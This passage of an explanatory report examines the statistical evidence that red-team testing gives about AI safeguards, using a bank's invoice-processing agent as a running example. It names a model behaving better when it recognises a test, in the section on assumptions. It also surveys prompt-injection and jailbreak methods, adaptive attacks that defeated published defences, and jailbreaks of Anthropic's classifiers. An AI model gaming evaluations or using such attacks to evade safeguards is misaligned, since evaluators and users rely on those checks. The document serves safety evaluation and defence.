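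A lockout also does little to reduce the total number of attempts that succeed. If 200 fraudsters send ten messages each, they make 2,000 attempts, and at a failure rate of 0.57% about eleven get through. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies volume by failure rate in the same way to estimate how many failures a model will produce in use. The paper calls the result a first-order approximation, because it assumes independent attempts and leaves out attackers who adapt. It also repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure, from strict to broad, because the estimate depends on what counts as a failure.

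### When some attacks work better than others

So far, every attempt has had the same chance of getting through. If a filter lets through 1% of messages, each message may have a 1% chance every time someone sends it. A fraudster can then send the same message all day and will almost certainly succeed. Alternatively, one message in a hundred may always get through while the other 99 never do. Repeating a failed message is then useless, but a fraudster can try new ones and keep using any that works.

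Language models seem to lie somewhere between these extremes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some requests must be repeated 10,000 or more times before a harmful answer appears. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the chance of success varies across harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If every request had the same chance, the share that survived *N* attempts would shrink exponentially. Under their model it shrinks more slowly, as *N*<sup>−α</sup>, where α is small if many requests are nearly unbreakable.

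After making 100 attempts at each request, the researchers could predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks can also reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small changes to the text did worse than a rival on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A red team that compares attacks on one try each may therefore spend weeks on the attack that is less effective over repeated tries.

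However, this method doesn't help with a perfectly clean result. It estimates the curve from observed successes, so when there are none, the best-fitting curve is one on which no attack ever succeeds.

### A campaign counts as one trial

Human red-teamers rarely make independent attempts, because they use the response to one message to write the next. All 520 messages might fail for the same reason, such as nobody on the team thinking to write in Portuguese. In that case, the last 500 failures add very little evidence to the first 20.

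Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore counts each campaign as one trial. A campaign is one complete attempt by one attacker or team, in which each step may depend on the last. An expert who makes a hundred probes, adjusting each in light of the one before, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur thinks people are most likely to misuse these formulas in the evaluator's favour by counting probes as trials.

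This count gives much weaker assurance. After one clean campaign, the upper bound on the next campaign's chance of success is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. After five, it is 45%. Bringing it down to 5% takes 59 clean campaigns. If each lasts twelve weeks and employs four specialists at £1,000 a day each, all 59 would cost about £14 million. At the ECB's normal pace of one test every three years, the bank would need more than 170 years to complete them.

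The bound is again a worst case. Someone might start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After five clean campaigns, they would give the sixth a one in seven chance of success. This estimate is more encouraging than the bound, but it depends on the starting assumption.

### How far a clean result should move an opinion

Kaur's framework concerns this kind of updating. It compares two hypotheses about a system. On the first, the rate of harm is unacceptable, say one in 1,000. On the second it is acceptable, say one in 2,000. As in Redwood's argument about scheming models, the strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier a clean result is if the system is acceptable. Kaur divides the probability of a clean result on the bad hypothesis by its probability on the good one:

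Λ = [(1 − *p*<sub>bad</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>good</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

This likelihood ratio is the reciprocal of Redwood's Bayes factor, so multiplying the odds that the system is bad by Λ gives the odds after the test. For 520 clean trials and the two rates above, Λ is 0.77. A director who thought the system was 50% likely to be bad before the test should still think it 44% likely afterward. If the rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, the same 520 trials give a ratio of 0.07, and the director's estimate falls from 50% to about 7%. Clean results are weaker evidence against rarer harms, because a rare harm would probably not have shown up in the test anyway.

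Kaur turns the formula round to find how many clean trials one needs in order to cut the odds by a given factor. These figures assume that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one:

| Unacceptable rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
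| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How much the evidence must reduce the odds that a system is unsafe depends on the stakes. If a regulator regards releasing an unsafe system as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the evidence must cut those odds a hundredfold before release makes sense. For a harm rate of one in 100, that takes 915 clean trials, which is easy. The eight public test suites Kaur examined each contain at most 2,100 prompts, far fewer than a harm rate of one in 10,000 would require.

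It follows that for any limit on the size of a test, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is too weak to certify anything. If *N*<sub>max</sub> is the largest feasible number of trials, *r* the acceptable rate as a fraction of the unacceptable one, and τ the likelihood ratio required, the boundary is approximately

*p*<sub>min</sub> = −ln τ / [*N*<sub>max</sub>(1 − *r*)]

Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the limit. A clean result on that many trials halves the odds only if the harm rate is above about one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is rarer than that, since nobody has good estimates of the rates. But if one is, the developer needs another kind of evidence, because a somewhat larger benchmark will not help. The limit of 100,000 is a judgement about cost, and it will rise as automated attacks get cheaper. Finding that many independent attacks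 may be harder than paying for them.

Kaur also asks when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 trials, the two are equally strong at a harm rate of about one in 750. The clean result is stronger above that rate, and at one in 100 it carries 1.4 times as much evidence. At that rate, however, a single failure is also evidence that the system is acceptable, because a bad system would produce about five failures in 520 trials and an acceptable one between two and three. This reasoning applies only to rates. If the claim is that the system *cannot* produce the harm, one reproduced failure refutes it, and Kaur points out that a clean result provides almost no evidence about such a claim.

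### Telling good systems from bad ones

For a campaign, the relevant rates are the chance that the team breaks an unacceptable system, *q*<sub>1</sub>, and the chance that it breaks an acceptable one, *q*<sub>0</sub>. Kaur measures the evidence from one clean campaign in bits, where one bit halves the odds that the system is bad:

κ = | log<sub>2</sub> [(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)] |

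If a red team that breaks 90% of bad systems and 10% of good ones fails to break a system, the odds that the system is bad fall by a factor of nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence for a harm rate of one in 1,000. If a second team breaks 90% of bad systems and 85% of good ones, each of its failures cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Five of its failures provide 2.92 bits, less than one failure by the first team. A team that breaks good and bad systems equally often provides no evidence when it fails.

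The bank should therefore choose a team by how often it fails against a system that is good enough, not by the attack success rate that testing firms advertise. The factor of 2 that Redwood expects from behavioural red-teaming is one bit on Kaur's scale.

These figures are consistent with the upper bound of 45% after five clean campaigns, because they come from a different question. Kaur's example assumes that the chance of a breach is either 90% or 10%. Five clean campaigns by the first team then provide almost 16 bits, enough to cut the odds of the 90% figure about 59,000-fold. They are much less useful for telling 10% from 1%, where they provide about 0.7 bits, so they give little comfort to a bank that would be alarmed to lose money in one campaign out of ten.

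Neither *q*<sub>1</sub> nor *q*<sub>0</sub> is easy to measure. Estimating *q*<sub>1</sub> requires a positive control that several teams attack. Estimating *q*<sub>0</sub> is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for *q*<sub>0</sub> where nobody can measure it, which errs on the cautious side. The values 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1 are illustrations and do not describe any real team.

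### Prompts that come in families

Even a fixed benchmark usually contains fewer independent trials than prompts. Its makers write a modest number of templates and produce variations on each, and a filter that blocks one variation will tend to block the others. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

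1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the average size of a family and ρ measures how strongly results within a family agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The bank's 520 messages would then be worth about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three would give a bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends calculating the final bound with a model that represents the families directly. A clean test also gives no estimate of ρ, since every family has the same result, so the bank has to take the value from an earlier test in which some attacks succeeded.

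In 2023, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. Kaur calculates from this that between 0.33% and 3.09% of harmful prompts would draw such a response. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response from the published numbers, even though users receive individual responses.

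### What Kaur's results depend on

All these results assume roughly independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter scorer who also counts borderline answers will find a higher rate of harm, which can put a rare harm back above the boundary. The results also depend on the two rates compared. If the alternative to one in 1,000 is "practically never" instead of one in 2,000, the same clean test carries about twice as much evidence. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formulas imply.

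The test inputs also have to resemble those the system will receive. Kaur compared two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. Most real users are not attackers, though, so this does not show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. There seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

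Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs. According to APIsec's *Automated, Comprehensive API Security Testing*, the company sells automated attacks on APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Such a firm stands to gain from the conclusion that a discriminating attack is worth thousands of benchmark prompts. However, readers can check the algebra, which Kaur calls elementary and whose core Kaur traces to the 1983 paper behind the rule of three. The warning about attack success rates also goes against the interests of anyone selling attacks.

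### Estimating what a test has not reached

The rule of three uses only the number of clean trials. Software testers have tried to learn more from what happened during those trials, using a method from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest for a month will miss some species. If many species were caught only once, many others were probably missed, but if every species was caught dozens of times, few are likely to be missing.

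*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another many randomly generated inputs. Each input is a caught insect, and the path it takes through the code is its species. The chance that the next input will take a new path is approximately the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs (the Good–Turing estimate). Hitting an undiscovered bug on an undiscovered path can't be more likely than hitting any undiscovered path, so the estimate also serves as an upper limit on the residual risk, which in this research means the chance that the next input will expose a bug.

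Böhme fuzzed libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. After twelve hours and 63.6 million inputs, the program had not crashed and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance had dropped to about 0.8 in a million. By then the fuzzer had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach, and Böhme suggests that a tester might reasonably stop.

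The rule of three would give a smaller upper limit on the chance of a crash than the species method, about 2.4 in a hundred million. But the species method is useful because it shows whether the test is still finding new behaviour. If two tests both end with no crashes after the same number of inputs, and one has stopped finding new paths while the other still finds one every minute, the second is the better candidate for another day of testing.

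The estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files, and only bugs that the checking tool can detect. It also assumes that the fuzzer draws inputs in the same way throughout. But most modern fuzzers learn from inputs that reach new code and steer towards more of them, so the chance of finding a given bug rises as the test goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that the ordinary estimates are systematically and substantially too low for these fuzzers. An engineer who trusts them may stop a test that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

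The estimate can also err in the other direction. One input can reach a thousand new pieces of code, and counting the pieces then makes the test look far less complete than it is. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an imaginary example in which the hundredth input enters a long unexplored branch and the estimated probability of a discovery jumps to an impossible 10.21. They instead count the inputs that reach unique pieces, which gives 0.03. In tests on real software with a fuzzer that does not learn, this cut the typical error to a fifth. For fuzzers that do learn, their best estimate was still too high by a factor of about 30 on average, and an older one was too low by a factor of more than 2,000.

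A human red team learns faster than any fuzzer, so the warning about low estimates applies even more strongly to it. It is also unclear what would count as a species. The bank could log every distinct way the agent responded to an attack and count those seen only once. If most of the responses logged in the final week were one-offs, the team was still discovering things when it stopped, and the bank would have good reason to pay for more time. But a precise probability calculated from such a log would be hard to defend.

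### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test can also record how close each attack came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. For each prompt, it measures the probability that the model will respond in the harmful way, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. Two prompts that both drew a refusal may have very different probabilities, such as one in a hundred and one in a billion.

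They then take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, since most of the danger comes from the worst prompts. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a high score is. The points tend to lie close to a straight line. Extending that line lets them estimate, from 1,000 test prompts, how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be.

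Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using models from 2024. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was much larger, about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. This matters because a low forecast makes a model seem safer than it is. In a smaller and more realistic trial, they correctly predicted three times out of four whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

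The method requires test prompts to come from the same source as the prompts in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that if a rare and dangerous kind of prompt is missing from the test, and ordinary prompts carry little information about it, no forecast that uses only ordinary prompts can anticipate it. They also checked the method on toxic messages from real users, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60.

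They propose training models so that their failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. Such training does not help a bank that rents its model from a supplier. The bank also could not easily use the original method unless the supplier reveals the model's probabilities or the bank pays for hundreds of answers to each prompt. Jones and colleagues also studied only attackers who do not adapt, and they warn that real ones may change their prompts to suit the model, as the bank's fraudster would once the first invoice was rejected.

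## How much does the result depend on the attackers and their methods?

If the bank's 520 test messages came from a public collection of known attacks, the filter may have blocked them only because its makers had studied the same collection. A real fraudster would not stick to that collection. Security researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs or changes it in response to the defence it faces. In October 2025, researchers from several competing AI companies measured how much difference adaptation makes.

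### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve published defences for language models. Some of the defences aim to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. Others aim to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, as the bank's fraudster does with an invoice. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but in the re-test the attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

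| Kind of defence | Idea | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions (3) | Added wording reminds the model which text to obey | Above 95% for all three |
| Training (3) | The developer trains the model on known attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate program flags suspicious text | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks (2) | The defender runs a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | One failed every time, the other 76% to 95% of the time |

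Two of the defences that use extra instructions had let through as few as 1% of stock attacks, and one that relies on training had a reported rate of 2%. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure these had beaten the defences and not just the scoring. They mostly kept each original paper's test tasks, so the rates for different defences are not comparable.

Nasr and colleagues got these results with existing kinds of attack. Many of the original evaluations had used a fixed set of attacks that once worked on older models, and some defences had been trained on similar examples. Other evaluations used automatic attacks that adjust themselves, but took them unchanged from earlier work and ran them with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, used the result of each attempt to improve the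 next, and used a lot of computing power. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 people. On a selection of tasks attempted by both people and an automatic search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people, taken together, succeeded every time.

One of these filters may still be useful to a bank. Nasr and colleagues think filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, though stacking several did not solve the problem. The researchers did not test anything like the bank's approver, who might stop a payment after the filter fails.

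### What "real" can mean

If people who want controls tested with "the methods real attackers use" mean methods already seen in use, their demand is too weak to support a claim about a determined attacker. The original evaluations largely met that demand, since they used real stock attacks that had worked before. The defences passed those tests but failed as soon as someone seriously tried to break them.

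Known attacks are still worth testing because they are easy to run and every attacker can find them. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that eleven previously known jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5 the day it came out. A developer would want to know about all eleven, but the count doesn't show how much harm any of them could do. Hall also writes for 0DIN, a security vendor with an interest in such findings.

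"Real" could also cover any method within the attacker's means, whether or not anyone has used it yet. This reading suits the bank better, but the bank must then say what those means are. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They argue that a defence is not secure if it can be broken by a day's computing on a cluster of ordinary processors. If a processor rents for £2 an hour, a hundred of them cost £4,800 for a day, which someone hoping to steal £60,000 might well pay but a fraudster hoping for £500 would not. Security certifiers grade the effort an attack requires on scales of attack potential.

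Finally, attackers will use some methods next year that do not exist yet. No team can try them now, so a test supports a claim about them only if they resemble methods the team did try. The history of one set of filters at Anthropic shows how uncertain it is to draw conclusions about new methods from tests of existing ones.

### Anthropic's classifiers, test by test

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check a language model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. They reasoned that an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable help with many steps, so one leaked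 answer would be much less useful.

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 of them actively took part over two months, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The paper estimates from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours on this, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with about the same detail as an unprotected model.

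One participant did seem to have succeeded. The investigators found that a fault in the surrounding software had let out up to 128 tokens, or fragments of words, after the filter had flagged the answer. They did not count this against the classifiers, which is fair if the claim is only that the classifier recognises dangerous answers. But it does count against the claim that dangerous answers do not reach the user, which is the one most people outside Anthropic would care about.

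The prototype was also impractical, because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic improved the system and, in February 2025, invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model protected by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. If the challenge had ended after five days, it would have been Anthropic's second test in which nobody found a universal jailbreak.

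Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not intervene during the week, although in real use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses in the classifiers. The successful attack therefore shows that the classifiers could be beaten, but not that the same person would have beaten them in real use.

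In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then retested the previous generation alongside its successors. They counted a breach as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Universal jailbreaks |
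|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, found after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, found after 100 hours |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the final version the most robust so far, with 0.005 high-risk breaches per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the first system in the table. That difference is large but rests on very few breaches. If the final version had the same breach rate as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. At the third system's rate, that chance would be 48%, so the test provides little evidence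 that the final version is more robust than the third. These calculations overstate the evidence because they treat every attempt as independent. The final test also took about 1,700 hours, less than half the effort of the public challenge.

The third system's history is more worrying. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. A reader who saw only the bounty results would have thought that this system had withstood every universal attack.

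The newest results are for Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers are also meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release in June 2026, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. SC Media reports that members of the public found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, in about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours.

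Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software weaknesses and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, nobody had yet reported a universal jailbreak.

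### Would a second team find the same things?

The experts who beat the third system had tools and skills that the bounty hunters presumably lacked. The result also depends heavily on which individuals take part. In the public challenge, one participant out of 339 found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's chart suggests that the 339 were only those who got past the first question, so the success rate among everyone who tried was probably even lower. If a company had hired two of the 339 at random to test independently, both would almost certainly have reported finding no universal jailbreak, and their agreement would have falsely reassured the company.

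A professional team would probably do better than these participants, who spent an average of eleven hours each. But professionals often read the same research and use the same tools, so they may share blind spots. A second team adds more if its members' backgrounds differ from those of the first team.

Teams can also disagree because they count different things. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Some such disputes arise because Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block many harmless requests that look a little like dangerous ones. Someone who gets one of these harmless requests past the classifier has beaten it but gained nothing dangerous. Similarly, a hidden instruction that makes the bank's agent sign its emails "Captain"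 gets past the filter but costs the bank nothing. One team might report this as a breach, while another might not record it.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent exercises in the AI industry and a large body of research. They concluded that it was still unclear what AI red-teaming means and what role it could play in regulation. They value the practice but say that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but achieve little. They offer a bank of questions to guide future exercises. Two teams that answer such questions differently are running different tests, so there is little reason to expect the same findings.

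If two teams run the same test separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one red team finds ten weaknesses in the bank's controls, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the weaknesses, there are 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 in total. The teams found 14 different ones between them, so about six remain undiscovered.

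This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If both teams tend to find the easy ones, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. The method also doesn't help when neither team finds anything. But the bank can at least take a small overlap as a sign that many weaknesses remain unfound, even if both teams are excellent.

The teams testing a product sometimes change from one version to the next. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, a first for an Anthropic model. If so, fewer findings for version 5.1 than for version 5 could mean that the safeguards had improved or that one of the more capable testers was missing.

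Anthropic also changed how it described its results. In June it said that nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak of Fable 5. In September it said it had no evidence of a *critical-severity* jailbreak of Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of a draft scale that Anthropic published after the dispute over Fable 5. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A universal jailbreak that only a few specialists could find and use might not reach the top level, so the two statements rule out different things.

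### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often cannot show which of two controls is safer or which of two testing firms is better, though buyers often want a single number that does. They draw an analogy with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40% of patients on the old one are alive after three. Nobody should conclude from this that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

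They found the same mistake in a published comparison of two ways of attacking a language model, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For each forbidden question, the first method collected 392 answers and used a program to pick the most promising, while the second collected only one. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. Most or all of the first method's advantage could therefore have come from having more tries.

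Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well an attacker could do just by repeating a question. They asked an older model, Llama 2, each of 160 questions fifty times, using a setting that made its answers vary more. The model gave at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83% of the questions. In an earlier study, the most successful of 17 sophisticated methods had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others had scored less than 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies scored answers somewhat differently, but anyone promoting a sophisticated attack should have to show that it works better than asking the same question fifty times.

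Even when two rates describe the same quantity, the measurements may be wrong. Most testers have a program, called a judge, decide whether each attack succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose attacks on two models really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first model it recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On the second it recognises 90% and miscounts 30%, and reports 60%. The second model looks more dangerous only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to publish the judge's error rates separately for each model and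 each attack method.

The questions used in a red-team test may not be harmful to answer. One study reported that over 80% of attacks got two OpenAI models to break the company's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten questions behind this figure and thought that answering would clearly break the rules for one question, clearly not break them for two, and be borderline for the other seven. A model that answered all ten would score very badly but might have broken the rules only once.

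This also changes how to read the re-test of the twelve defences. A 2% success rate for stock attacks is roughly the share of known attacks that work, while a 96% rate for adaptive attacks is roughly the share of goals that a persistent attacker eventually reaches. The original researchers may have measured the first correctly, but they were wrong to treat it as evidence about the second.

Some comparisons are more reliable. SC Media reports that an automated attack of up to 400 turns, run by Anthropic, succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Since the attack was apparently the same, the newer safeguards probably resist it better. But Anthropic says most of the tasks were simple and unlike real hacking, so the figures don't measure the chance that a serious attack would succeed.

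Hall's figures are harder to interpret. 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. Some of this drop is surely progress, but 0DIN calls 11 a minimum because it had to stop testing Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew the model.

### What testers cannot do, and what access can replace

Unlike criminals, red teams must obey the law, stay within an agreed scope and finish by an agreed date. Thousands of criminals can work on the same filter for years and sell each other whatever they discover. The bank cannot pay for testing on that scale, but it can save its testers time by telling them what a criminal would have to find out.

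Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. The attacker may see everything inside it, only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or only the text it produces. For one of the hidden checks, they also compared attackers who knew how the defence worked with attackers who didn't. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with it, so keeping the design secret seems to have given the defender a little protection. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker will learn how a system works, so they would regard 95% as the relevant figure.

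More access to a model does not always help an attacker. Attacks that use calculations inside the model were less reliable than attacks that work directly with text, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend text-based attacks. When they attacked the filters, however, they used the filter's confidence score after each attempt to tell whether they were getting closer. Anthropic's automated attack on Fable 5 could go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked it, which a criminal generally can't do.

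The bank could therefore give its red team the filter's score for every message, the agent's written instructions and the approvers' work schedule. It can't let the team bribe an approver, but it can ask one approver to approve whatever the team sends. The bank would then learn whether the monitoring catches a corrupt employee, though not how likely its employees are to become corrupt.

If the team fails despite this help, the result is stronger evidence that the controls work than a failure without it would be. If the team succeeds, the bank has to ask whether a criminal could have obtained the same help or managed without it. Even information that seems well protected may be available to a criminal, since former employees also know the approvers' schedule.

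### An attacker who gets cheaper

A test can become out of date even if the system doesn't change. Suppose AI agents make it cheap for a fraudster to write and send invoices, but the invoices use only tricks that the red team tried. The team's list of attack methods is still accurate, but its estimate of how often a fraudster would use them may be far too low. The 520 blocked messages are fairly reassuring about a fraudster who sends ten messages, but not if agents lead the same fraudster to send 1,000.

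Human attackers' advantage over automated attacks in the study of the twelve defences may also have shrunk. Nasr and colleagues said only that it held "at least for now", and AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025. A bank that chose human testers because of that study should check whether an automated attack would now find more.

Better tools for attackers can also make an old breach look less serious. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a weakness in widely used software that became public in December 2021. On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak would be severe if it made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the weakness. This is sensible if the scale measures what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. But the score doesn't measure whether the filter works, and as powerful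 models spread, a filter could fail just as often while its failures score lower and lower.

It makes sense for the bank to record which attacks the red team tried, what they cost, and how many attempts the team assumed a fraudster would make. When the assumed cost or number of attempts is no longer realistic, the bank needs a new test, even if the three years the ECB normally allows have not passed.

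## Which governance controls can a red team test?

Even a skilled red team can attack some of the bank's five controls only indirectly. An attack tests a control if the control is supposed to respond to something an attacker does and responds soon enough for the team to see. The input filter meets both conditions, since it either blocks a forged invoice or lets it through. The board's quarterly review hardly meets either, because it responds to reports of losses and alerts, not to invoices, and a twelve-week test will include at most one meeting.

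| Control | A test the team could run | What a breach would show | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Send invoices that carry hidden instructions | This version lets through at least one kind of attack | Attacks nobody tried |
| Approval above £10,000 | Submit a plausible forged invoice on a busy Friday | The rule has a gap, or this approver overlooked the fraud | Whether an approver would take a bribe, and how carefully staff check on ordinary days |
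| Activity monitoring | Send unusual payments to an account the team controls | No alert appeared, or nobody read it | Frauds that look like normal business |
| Incident procedure | Let staff discover a fraud, then time how long they take to stop the agent | Nobody knew who could stop it, or stopping it took too long | Whether the bank would promptly report a real and embarrassing loss |
| Quarterly board review | Hand over a genuine finding and follow what happens to it | The finding never reached the board, or nobody acted on it | Whether the board accepts a sensible amount of risk |

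The filter is a technical barrier and the approval is a human decision. Monitoring and the incident procedure provide detection and response, and the board's review is an organisational process. The bank also has duties that involve no attacker, such as documenting how the agent works.

### Vulnerabilities and boundaries

SC Media distinguishes two ways to test a technical barrier: a vulnerability test checks whether someone can make the system fail in a harmful way, and a boundary test checks whether a control enforces its intended limit. In its example, an AI agent answers questions from a company's internal documents. The agent passed a vulnerability scan because planted instructions could not make it run malicious code or leak passwords. But it gave classified files to unauthorized people, and nobody had checked whether the search tool enforced each user's permissions.

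Both tests can use the same malicious inputs, but the testers examine different evidence. A vulnerability tester might read the agent's answers for leaked secrets. A boundary tester checks whether the search tool returned the file, because the control has already failed once the file reaches the model, even if the model never quotes it.

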